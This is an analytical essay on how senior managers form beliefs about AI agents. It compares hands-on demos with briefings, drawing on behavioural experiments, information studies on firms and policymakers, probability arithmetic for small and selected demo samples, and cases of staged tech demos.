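People often choose best when they have both a description and experience, according to a review by Fantino and Navarro (2012) that Wulff and colleagues mention. A description can include an outcome that a small sample missed. But it probably helps only if people still use it after seeing a few results of their own, and the switching experiment suggests that they may not.

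### The hot stove effect

In the gambling experiments, a bad draw cost nothing and people could press the button again. Outside the laboratory, people tend to stop using things that disappoint them. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of learning the hot stove effect. They proposed it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, a tendency researchers usually attribute to character or culture.

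Someone learning from experience keeps choosing an option they overrate, sees how it really performs and corrects the mistake, but they avoid an option they underrate and so never get the evidence that would correct them.

Suppose an agent does a certain job properly 70% of the time, and 100 managers each try it once. About 30 see it fail. If they judge by what they saw and never try again, they will go on believing that it can't do the job. The other 70 see a success and at first rate the agent too highly, but they keep using it, see some failures and end up close to the true figure. The average belief across all 100 managers is then

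$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

This is well below 70%, even though the first trials were a fair sample and none of the managers started out biased against AI.

Real managers are unlikely to conclude from one failure that an agent never works, and they may keep using it. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias still arises if people use an option less when they think it is worse. A manager who gives the agent only an occasional minor task after a failed demo will learn about it more slowly than a manager who was impressed.

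The effect should be weaker where managers have other sources of evidence. A colleague's results can correct a bad first impression, and so can a company rule that every team must retest the agent after an upgrade. Overestimates may also last long enough to do damage, for example when a manager signs a three-year contract the day after a good demo, before regular use could correct the inflated belief.

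### Memory favours stories

A demo might also affect beliefs for longer than a report because people remember it better. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) measured how quickly stories and statistics fade from memory. Nearly 1,000 people guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of a hypothetical product was positive. Each participant considered three products and knew that, before any further information, every share of positive reviews was equally likely.

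For one product, participants received a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which was a single positive or negative review with a few sentences about the customer's experience. In one story, a customer got stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. For the third product, participants received nothing. They gave their guesses immediately and again a day later, with money at stake both times.

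| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief immediately (percentage points) | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Average shift remaining a day later (percentage points) | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 33% |
| Participants who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more influence than the story at first, but less than half as much the next day. By then, only 7% of participants could recall the exact figures. The main reason seems to be that statistics are easy to confuse with one another. The advantage of stories grew when the researchers raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic helped them remember it.

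A demo, like a story, is a single detailed case. The manager also takes part in it, which might make it even more memorable, though this experiment can't show that. The experiment also measured memory after only one day and excluded participants who had written the information down. Managers with the benchmark report in front of them don't need to remember the figures, so the result matters most when they rely on unchecked impressions in a meeting months later.

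People may struggle to discount a story even when they remember that they should. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), participants saw one analyst's verdict on a hypothetical company, either alone or with a short story supporting it. They then learned that some of the verdicts were irrelevant because they concerned a different company. An irrelevant verdict still shifted beliefs by about 1 percentage point when shown alone and by 4.2 points when shown with a story. Participants were also more confident in their beliefs after the irrelevant stories.

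A shift of 4.2 points is small, and the leftover effect disappeared when the stories were neutral instead of favourable or unfavourable, but a successful demo is hardly neutral. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them, so asking managers whether a demo swayed them may not reveal much.

### What people learn from trying a product

Marketing researchers have studied what happens when customers try a product, which is closer to a demo. Hoch (2002) reviewed this research in *Product Experience Is Seductive* and concluded, "Personal experience is overrated." Hoch accepts that people learn quickly when feedback is clear and painful, but argues that much experience is ambiguous and that people don't notice the ambiguity.

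Hoch uses "ambiguous" to mean open to more than one interpretation. People can recognise when an experience is merely unclear and give it little weight, but when it supports two interpretations, they often settle on one without realising there was another. For example, an agent that pauses halfway through a task to ask a question might be careful or stuck, and a manager who came hoping to be impressed will probably conclude that it is being careful.

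Experience also seems impartial. People are suspicious of advertisements because they know somebody is trying to persuade them, but they let their guard down when they try the product themselves. This seems especially relevant to hands-on demos, because the vendor's control is less obvious than in a staged demo. The vendor may have chosen the task, prepared the files and rehearsed the demo, but the result seems like the manager's own discovery because the manager typed the instructions.

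A sales pitch can strengthen this effect. Hoch cites an experiment by Kempf and Laczniak in which advertising before a trial made people think the trial was more informative. He also cites his own work with Schkade on forecasting, in which people relied too heavily on past cases and were just as confident when the data were not very informative. This last result is the most relevant to calibration because it suggests that managers could be as confident in their forecasts after an uninformative demo as after a thorough test.

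Hoch's argument applies only partly to AI because it draws mainly on research about consumer goods. In many of those markets, the brands are so similar that people learn little from trying one. AI agents vary much more, so managers can learn more from a trial.

Some research also shows that trying a product can correct a buying mistake. Shoppers tend to buy products with many features and then often feel overwhelmed by them, according to *5 Things I Know about Marketing*, the Marketing Science Institute's interview with Hamilton. In experiments by Hamilton and Thompson (2007), reported in *Is There a Substitute for Direct Experience?*, people who had more contact with a product thought about it more concretely and cared more about whether it was easy to use. Their preferences also moved away from the product with the most features, according to the press release *Test-drive* (2007).

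Trying an agent could therefore stop a manager from buying it because of a long list of capabilities. But managers need to judge more than ease of use, since an agent that is very easy to use can still get the accounts wrong. A manager may not need a trial to get the benefit. The Smith School of Business (2007) reports that people who imagine step by step how they would use a product may form preferences closer to those they would form by using it.

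People are likely to act on whatever they conclude from a trial. *Attitude-Behavior Consistency* compared trials with advertising and found that opinions based on a trial predicted purchases very well, while opinions based on advertising predicted them much less well. Direct experience can also make a product harder to promote, and *(Poor) Seeing is Believing* (Ert, Raz and Heiman, 2016) examined such cases. A misleading demo may do more harm than an equally misleading brochure, because a manager is more likely to spend money because of it.

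### Predictions for a manager after a demo

None of these experiments gave managers an AI agent to try, so what they imply about demos is prediction. The main predictions are specific enough to test:

- **Small samples.** After a demo with no errors, managers will give a lower probability to occasional failures than managers who have only read the agent's failure rate. This should hold even if the first group has read the failure rate too.
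- **Recency.** If managers keep trying tasks until they feel satisfied, the last few results will influence them most. In a session with a fixed number of tasks, the order should matter little.
- **Hot stove effect.** A year later, managers whose first attempt failed will underestimate agents by more than managers whose first attempt succeeded overestimate them.
- **Memory.** Some days after a presentation with both a demo and a benchmark score, managers will remember what the agent did and few will remember the score. If they learn that the vendor rehearsed the task, their estimates will fall, but not all the way back to where they started.
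- **Product trial.** Managers will prefer the agent that was easiest to use, and their confidence will depend little on how many outcomes they checked.

A smooth demo should make managers underestimate rare failures, while a failed demo should leave some of them too pessimistic about AI for a long time.

The predictions are also uncertain because a demo differs from the gambles. Olschewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that most of the research uses a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and get numbers as feedback. Someone who draws a 4 or a 0 knows what happened, while a manager often can't check an agent's answer during a demo. The computer in the experiments also draws outcomes at random, whereas a vendor chooses tasks likely to go well, so a manager could watch fifty and still have an unrepresentative sample.

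The largest difference is that the gambles have fixed odds, while an agent's odds change whenever the developer releases a better model. Wulff and colleagues included only experiments in which each option's odds stayed the same from one draw to the next, so an old draw was as informative as a new one, and more draws brought people closer to the truth. With an agent, old results go out of date. This probably makes the hot stove effect worse, because the opinion of a manager who gave up after a failure becomes more outdated with each release.

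Giving extra weight to recent outcomes is a mistake when a gamble's odds are fixed, but it can be sensible with an AI agent, because newer versions may perform differently. Suppose a manager gives an agent ten tasks in January and it completes five, then gives a newer version ten similar tasks in November and it completes eight. Weighting all twenty results equally gives an estimated success rate of 65%, but the best estimate for the current version is probably closer to 80%.

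## What happens when managers are told about AI rather than shown it?

The case for demos depends on what managers would have learned from simply being told about AI. A briefing costs little, can summarise hundreds of cases in a few minutes, and can include rare failures that a short demo would probably miss. No known experiment has given some managers a demo and others a briefing and then scored both groups' forecasts. But researchers have given randomly chosen managers and firms information about AI, and these studies provide decent evidence on how much description changes people's beliefs, and a little on whether it makes those beliefs more accurate.

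### Good news and bad news in two minutes

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports a study of about 2,000 people in the United States and the UK who supervise at least one employee. In November 2025, each watched one of three videos, which were all about two minutes long and had the same narrator. One summarised studies in which AI made workers more productive. Another summarised evidence that AI can displace workers, including early signs of this in the labour market. The third, used as the comparison, gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are based.

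Managers then said how likely they were to adopt more AI in their team, whether they would argue for more AI in their organisation, and how they expected their team's headcount to change over the next year.

The productivity video had no detectable average effect on any of these answers. The displacement video lowered intended adoption by 0.40 standard deviations and willingness to argue for AI by 0.44. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person. About two thirds of the managers who saw the displacement video scored below the comparison group's average, compared with the half or so expected if it had no effect. The video also lowered intended staffing by 0.2 standard deviations.

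The good news about productivity probably had little effect because most managers already believed it. Before the videos, more than 70% felt positive about AI and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. Only 13% expected it mainly to displace labour, so the bad news was more of a surprise. The productivity video did influence some managers who had less reason to believe its message beforehand. Among those whose teams rarely used AI, it raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations. It also helped among managers with little authority over technology and those whose executives gave AI weak support.

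The displacement video had a similar effect on most kinds of manager. The main exception was those who had been planning to hire, who cut back their AI plans more than the others did.

It's odd that managers wanted both less AI and fewer staff. If they saw AI as a substitute for people, evidence that it replaces people should have made them want more of it. Lower perceived benefits and higher perceived risks statistically account for about 70% of the fall in intended adoption, but very little of the fall in staffing. The researchers speculate that the video made managers more uncertain in general. That seems plausible, since a manager who has just heard unsettling news might postpone all kinds of decisions.

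The experiment can't show whether either video made managers more accurate about AI. It measured intentions and attitudes a few minutes after the video, and nobody made a dated forecast that researchers could score. A manager who became more reluctant to use AI might have learned something true about displacement, or might have given up a tool that would have helped the team. The result does show that a briefing can be as selective as a demo. Both videos drew on published research, but managers' reactions depended largely on which one they saw.

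### Do people act on what they hear?

People can state intentions without acting on them, and they forget most statistics within a day or so. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) therefore provides a more demanding test by tracking German firms for a year after telling them about AI. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), the plan registered shortly before the survey, called for about 6,000 firms in three groups. One group would read about recent studies that found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, another would learn how many firms in their own industry had adopted AI, and the third would receive no information.

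Both kinds of information raised firms' estimates of AI's productivity potential. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions. Firms that already used AI also cut their prices when they learned about their competitors' adoption.

These firms responded to the same kind of good news that did not sway American and British managers. Timing may explain much of the difference, because Menkhoff ran the survey in June 2024, when fewer firms had formed a view of generative AI.

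Firms raised their estimates whether they had started low or high. If the information had only corrected mistakes, firms whose estimates were higher than the evidence supported should have lowered them. Either the most optimistic firms had also been underestimating AI, or some of them just became more enthusiastic.

Politicians also act on briefings, at least when acting is easy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited a random group of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later, and attending the session raised that chance by 10 percentage points. The mayors' beliefs about the letters also lasted and spread to their tax officials.

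A reminder letter is a very simple policy, though. A mayor can adopt one without reorganising a department, which is rarely true of an AI agent.

### How far should evidence move somebody?

A manager can go wrong by ignoring good evidence or by trusting weak evidence too much. Researchers usually judge this against Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount of movement for a given belief and a given piece of evidence. In the version that Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use, both the belief and the evidence have a bell-shaped uncertainty around them:

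$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + k\,(Y - \mu_{\text{old}}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}^2}{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_Y^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's estimate, $Y$ is the result they hear about, and each $v$ is a standard deviation, which measures uncertainty. The weight $k$ is the share of the gap between $\mu$ and $Y$ that the person should close. It is larger when they were unsure to begin with and when the evidence is precise.

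Suppose a manager expects an agent to save a team 10% of its hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and then reads about a trial that found 20%. If the trial's result is uncertain by 5 points, $k$ is 0.5 and the manager should raise the estimate to 15%. If it is uncertain by 10 points, $k$ is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 12%.

Vivalt and Coville tested how closely officials follow this rule, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers estimated the effects of development programmes, saw evaluation results, and then estimated the effects again. At the start, the policymakers were more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

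All three groups changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. These two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would imply from the same starting belief. They could also make people overconfident, with a range for the true effect 31% narrower than it should be.

People did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval containing the same information. Telling managers that an agent completed 12 of 15 tasks may therefore work better than giving them a success rate of 80% with a margin of error.

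Hjort and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern when they gave 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials changed their beliefs more after large studies than after small ones, though the difference was probably still smaller than it should have been. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. The researchers found little sign that good news counted for more than bad, but they couldn't measure this precisely. The evidence therefore seems stronger that people give too little weight to precision than that they favour good news. This matters for AI because so many of the striking results come from a handful of tasks or a single company.

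Menkhoff's firms also departed from the rule by raising their estimates without becoming more certain. In this simple model, new evidence always makes people more certain. The firms may have doubted that results from other companies would apply to their own. If so, their caution was reasonable, and the model wrongly assumes that every result is equally relevant to everyone.

### Arguments and briefings about risk

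Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so studies of arguments about this risk can show only whether the arguments changed people's estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, and estimated the chance again.

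In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average started at 24% and rose by only about 1.3%. Much of the movement could easily be noise, because estimates shifted more in both directions when people answered with a slider, which makes it hard to select the same number twice.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last in how much it raised their estimates. Asking an audience whether a briefing was convincing may therefore be an unreliable way to judge whether it changed their beliefs.

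Counterarguments seemed to matter more than the arguments. In the first, much smaller poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. People weren't randomly assigned to see the objections, so other differences between the polls might have contributed.

A longer event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies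 developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

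The expert row amounts to two people changing their minds, so it says very little.

The survey had no control group, but 29 people moved up and 6 moved down, which looks too one-sided to be noise. The event probably changed people's answers. It's less clear that their beliefs changed as much, because they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped run the study.

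Estimates rose at the event even though Kestin raised objections, whereas objections seemed to lower estimates in the AI Impacts poll. One likely reason is that Soares was there to answer Kestin's objections. Whoever speaks last in a briefing may have more influence than the balance of the material would suggest.

Attendees also became more confident, especially those who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares treat this as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. It could equally be a warning sign, because an hour with one author is a small sample of expert opinion, and a newcomer who leaves both more worried and more certain could be less well calibrated than before.

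The evidence from senior officials is weaker still. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Its policy adviser leticiagarcia (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three publicly supported the group's campaign, which described AI as an extinction risk. People outside the group had warned it at the start that lawmakers would never back such strong wording.

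That is an impressive result for a campaign, but it can't show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. The adviser didn't record what the lawmakers believed beforehand and had no comparison group, and the lawmakers who agreed to meet may already have been worried. Supporting a campaign also reveals less about a person's beliefs than a probability estimate would.

The adviser's best opening was a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. In the AI Impacts poll, by contrast, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument. It gave an expert estimate of the risk, such as 5%, and one reader suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate lowered theirs towards that number. The statement ControlAI used contains no number, so it could only add to a lawmaker's concern.

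People also weigh briefings against whatever experience of AI they already have. Most of the parliamentarians had used chatbots only occasionally, for basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer called ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The adviser found this attitude fairly common and thought it made it harder for people to take the risks seriously.

### Does being told move people towards the truth?

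The clearest evidence comes from *Innovation without borders?*, in which Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. On average, the firms guessed 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then told a random half of them the actual share, which they had calculated from an earlier round of the same survey.

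Firms that had guessed too low raised their expectations of how many competitors would invest in future, while firms that had guessed too high lowered theirs. Firms that had guessed about right barely changed theirs. We would expect this pattern if firms were correcting their mistakes, so it's more reassuring than the across-the-board increase among Menkhoff's firms.

Firms only partly corrected their guesses, giving the true figure an average weight $k$ of about 0.35. A firm that had guessed 14% and then learned that the true share was 28% would typically revise its guess to about 19%.

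People seem to give forecasts much less weight than measured facts. Hiring Lab told members of the public in the United States and Japan what experts expected generative AI to do to jobs. In Japan, people moved their own one-year forecasts only about 3% of the way toward the experts'. Some of this caution is sensible, since the experts could be wrong, while the share of firms that had already invested was a measured fact.

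The firms that learned about their competitors also expected to put more of their investment into AI over the next year, 10.1% compared with 8.3% for the other firms. It's much less clear that this was an improvement, because the share of competitors investing in AI doesn't directly show whether their investments paid off, and some of those competitors may have been copying each other. A firm's forecast of its own returns could get worse even as its beliefs about its rivals became more accurate.

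In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) show that employers can treat these questions separately. They asked German tax advisers how much of the work in four jobs could be automated, then showed some of them a government research institute's estimates. These were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The advisers' initial guesses were lower, and those who saw the institute's figures raised their estimates towards them, particularly for clerks and assistants.

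The managers did not change their overall hiring or firing plans, and the researchers found no change in the vacancies the managers actually advertised. But the managers expected more revenue and profit, and planned more training.

This was probably a sensible response to the evidence. The institute's figure is the share of a job's core tasks that current technology could do, with every task counted equally. It measures technical feasibility rather than adoption, and many firms still employ tax clerks. The advisers raised their estimates of what technology can do now without assuming that the jobs would soon disappear. A shortage of clerks in Germany may have made that easier, because firms that already struggle to hire have less reason to plan cuts.

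This evidence suggests that telling decision-makers a specific, relevant fact moves their beliefs perhaps a third of the way towards it, and that what they do next depends on whether they can act and what they think the fact implies. A demo should not find it hard to improve on that, but it could fail by moving managers too far. None of these experiments scored managers' forecasts of how AI would affect their own organisations, so the benefit of telling them about AI is clearest for facts about the present.

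## Why can a successful demo mislead a senior manager?

A successful demo should raise a manager's opinion of an AI agent only a little if a mediocre agent would probably have done just as well. Demos tend to be easy for mediocre agents because they cover few tasks, the vendor often picks those tasks, and they leave out most of the steps in the real job. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how much each of these matters.

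### A handful of successes

Suppose an agent completes all five tasks in a demo. If it fails on a share $p$ of tasks like these, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the one that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

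After five successes out of five, the manager can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than 45% of the time. After ten out of ten, that limit falls to 26%.

A manager who began by thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% equally probable should now expect the agent to succeed about 86% of the time. The 45% limit on the failure rate shows how far off that estimate could still be, but it doesn't mean a failure rate that high is likely.

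For longer runs there is a shortcut called the rule of three. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the limit is roughly $3/n$. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, gives it for samples of more than 30, and at the size of a demo it is too rough:

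| Tasks completed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Managers may not need 95% confidence for a cheap, reversible decision. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* similarly notes that researchers may want a different confidence level for early medical studies. At 80% confidence, 0.20 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the limit after five successes falls to 28%.

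If an agent completes all five tasks in a demo, a manager who doubted that it could do the job at all has good reason to reconsider. An agent that succeeds only half the time would complete all five about 3% of the time. But the demo barely distinguishes an agent that fails on one task in ten, which would complete all five 59% of the time, from one that fails on one in twenty, which would do so 77% of the time. The first agent would leave twice as many mistakes to fix.

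This assumes that the manager would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to demos, because AI agents often fail by producing something wrong that looks right. According to Stack Overflow's *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* (2026), software developers have learned to recognise such answers by using the tools a lot, and they need to know the subject well to catch them. If a manager would spot only half of an agent's failures during a session, five apparent successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 90%.

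### Successes that somebody picked

Suppose a manager knows that a vendor's agent is either a good one that succeeds 90% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 30%, and thinks the two are equally likely. The manager picks a task and the agent completes it. A good agent was three times as likely as a poor one to do that ($0.9/0.3$), so the odds are now 3 to 1 that the agent is good, a probability of 75%.

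If the vendor instead ran the agent five times beforehand and shows a recording of a run that worked, the manager learns only that at least one run in five succeeded. A good agent would almost certainly manage that, but so would most poor ones:

$$\frac{1-(1-0.9)^5}{1-(1-0.3)^5} = \frac{0.99999}{0.832} \approx 1.2$$

The odds that the agent is good are now only 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Showing more recordings doesn't help much. Five recordings, each picked from its own five rehearsals, favour the good agent by $1.2^5$, or about 2.5 to 1. That is weaker evidence than a single success that nobody picked, which favours the good agent by 3 to 1. A manager who didn't know about the rehearsals would calculate $3^5$, or 243 to 1.

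In October 2016, the carmaker Tesla released a staged demo video in which a Model X appears to drive itself through California. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified that the car had followed a predetermined route that the team had mapped in 3D (Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2023). He also said that drivers had taken over during test runs and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself.

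Nobody has published the number of test runs, so we can't calculate how much the video should have changed a viewer's mind. Elluswamy testified that the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, rather than what customers could buy in 2016. That makes the video a capability forecast, but its caption presented the capability as current.

A presenter can also change what the audience thinks the AI was asked to do. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google later confirmed it had used still images and written prompts. In one scene Gemini appeared to invent a guessing game with a map, but a person had written the rules and given it examples. Google had published many of the prompts on the day it released the video. In one of them, described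 in Chen's *How it's Made* (2023), Gemini was given three photographs of a hand and a hint that they showed a game, and it correctly answered rock, paper, scissors. When it was shown only the fist, it had described a person knocking on a door. The outputs were real, but anyone who watched only the video would have credited Gemini with work that people had done.

Live demos have a similar problem, because a vendor can pick a task that the agent nearly always completes. A good agent and a poor one may then be almost equally likely to succeed, even if the vendor hides nothing. Before Steve Jobs demonstrated the iPhone on stage in January 2007, Apple's engineers had worked out a "golden path", a fixed sequence of actions that the unfinished phone could usually get through without failing. MacRumors' *Former Apple Engineer Gives Behind-the-Scenes Look at the Original iPhone Introduction* (2013)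 recounts that sending an email and then browsing the web worked fine, but the reverse order might not. The engineers also set the display to show five bars of signal regardless of the real strength. After six days of rehearsals, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac, the team still hadn't got through the whole presentation without a problem.

The iPhone became one of the most successful products ever sold, so a viewer who dismissed it after learning that its demo was staged would have been badly wrong. Because good and bad products can both have staged demos, a manager who learns that a demo was staged should mostly return to what they believed before seeing it, unless the vendor lied about the staging, which is a reason to distrust the vendor.

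Hands-on demos can have a golden path too, if the manager follows the vendor's worksheet in the vendor's order.

### Steps that happen after the demo

A demo usually covers only part of a job. If an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, and the job fails when any step fails, the chance that it completes $n$ steps is $r^n$. At 95% reliability per step:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

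A demo of the first three steps would succeed 86% of the time, but the agent would finish the whole twenty-step job only about a third of the time. The manager could easily see a fair sample of those three steps and still be far too optimistic about the whole job.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which is often wrong. At the other extreme, an agent might misunderstand 5% of jobs from the start, get every step of those jobs wrong, and do the rest perfectly. Each step would still succeed 95% of the time, and so would whole jobs of any length. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a vendor has little reason to show the hard ones.

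The calculation also assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. Current agents often do, for example by running a program they have written, reading the error message and trying again. If an agent corrects a share $c$ of its errors before they do any damage, its reliability per step rises to $r + (1-r)c$:

| Errors the agent corrects | Reliability per step | Completes ten steps | Completes twenty steps |
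|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% | 60% |
| Four fifths | 99% | 90% | 82% |

For software, a 95% success rate per step is almost certainly too pessimistic. An agent that completes half of its day-long programming tasks, each with perhaps a hundred steps, must get about 99.3% of steps right after corrections. Using the 95% example to argue that agents can't do long jobs is circular, because the assumed error rate already implies that most long jobs will fail.

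In an interview summarised in CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering*, Levie says that agents have fewer ways to find their own mistakes outside software. An engineer can run tests to check whether new code has broken anything, but no calculation shows whether a contract is correct, and its weaknesses may appear only when the other side's lawyers mark it up. Self-correction also removes the obvious errors first. The remaining errors are more likely to look right, so a manager is less likely to catch them in a demo.

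Even when every step succeeds, the steps left out of the demo still take time. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours: three to draft, and seven to check the terms, compare earlier agreements and negotiate. An agent that drafts it in six minutes saves 97% of the drafting time, which is all the manager sees, but only 29% of the total. If the lawyer then spends an extra hour checking the draft because they didn't write it, the saving falls to 19%. The manager might forecast that the legal team could handle ten times as many contracts, when it could handle only about a quarter more.

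### Levie's argument about chief executives

Levie warned in May 2026 that chief executives are especially prone to being misled by the "happy path" because they are so far from the "last mile" of checking, correcting and integrating. He wrote that they often don't consider "the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen". In one of his examples, an executive makes an impressive prototype but doesn't have to review the code and fix it before customers use it.

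Levie called the condition "AI psychosis". In Techdirt's *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with the argument but objects to the label because many psychologists and psychiatrists consider it misleading. He adds security, legal compliance and making a product usable by disabled people to the list of work that chief executives rarely see. He also reports that readers had sent him four examples in three months of chief executives enthusiastically ordering everyone to use AI. These examples are a reason to take the idea seriously, but readers are less likely to send in examples of chief executives who tried an agent and reacted sensibly.

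In the *CXOTalk* interview, Levie included himself, recalling that he first thought AI would automate everything. He thinks he got over this in perhaps a couple of weeks, once he had run into bugs and the work of reviewing, but he said the feeling returns when a new model comes out. If other executives are similar, their forecasts will be worst just after a demo or a release, which is also when they are most likely to be discussing what to buy. But Levie runs a software company and may have recovered unusually fast.

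His remedy is to use AI so much that the remaining human work becomes visible. Box sells AI products to large companies, so this advice suits its business more obviously than his warning about over-excited customers does. But an executive who makes twenty prototypes and puts none of them into service has seen only how AI performs when nothing goes wrong. More use helps mainly if executives carry some of the work through to completion.

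*Zendesk's CEO got real-life AI lessons from vibe coding an app* (Brady, 2026) describes how Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the customer-service software company, and his son Will, a college basketball player, had an AI build an app to help college teams find players. The work was easy and exciting at first, but the early success hid problems. Will noticed that some of the recommendations didn't sound right, and they found security problems and spent hours debugging. Two basketball managers told them that the app matched about 70% of what was already on sale. Eggemeier says the project made him a better leader on AI. This is one case, in his own telling, but the person who first noticed the errors was the one who knew basketball.

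Levie's argument seems not to apply to the many chief executives who stay close to the work. The founder of a ten-person company may check the contracts personally, and a founder who answers customers' emails will soon hear about an agent that gives customers wrong answers. Distance seems to depend on company size and habits rather than job title. However, customers complain only about mistakes that reach them, so if staff spend their evenings correcting the agent's work, the founder may hear nothing.

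Levie's argument would explain why executives at larger firms in the four-country survey expect more from AI without using it more, since they are usually further from the work. But large firms may also have more to gain, because they can spread the cost of building an agent over more work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare executives' forecasts with results.

### Do executives save more time than their staff?

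If executives mostly see AI working as intended, they should report larger benefits from it than their staff do. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) seems to show this. Section, which sells AI training, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at large companies in the United States, the UK and Canada. In the January edition, 24% of workers said AI saved them no time and another 44% said it saved less than four hours a week, leaving about a third who reported saving four hours or more.

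Solis (2026) cites press coverage in which 33% of top executives said they saved four to eight hours a week, 24% said eight to twelve, and 19% said more than twelve. Section's summary doesn't include these figures. In total, 76% of top executives reported saving at least four hours a week, more than twice the share for the whole workforce.

The gap is smaller among people who regularly use AI. *AI at Work* (2026), a June survey by the Boston Consulting Group, found that among regular users, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline office staff saved at least eight hours a week. The two surveys use different thresholds, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap in Section's survey probably comes from staff who barely use AI.

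Executives also get better tools and more help. In the June edition, which covered 5,026 US workers, Section found that top executives were more than twice as likely as staff who manage nobody to have agent-capable tools from their employer, and five times as likely to have had training on agents. Their work may also suit AI better, if they spend much of the week reading summaries and drafting messages. An executive could therefore truthfully report saving ten hours but wrongly assume that everyone else saves as much.

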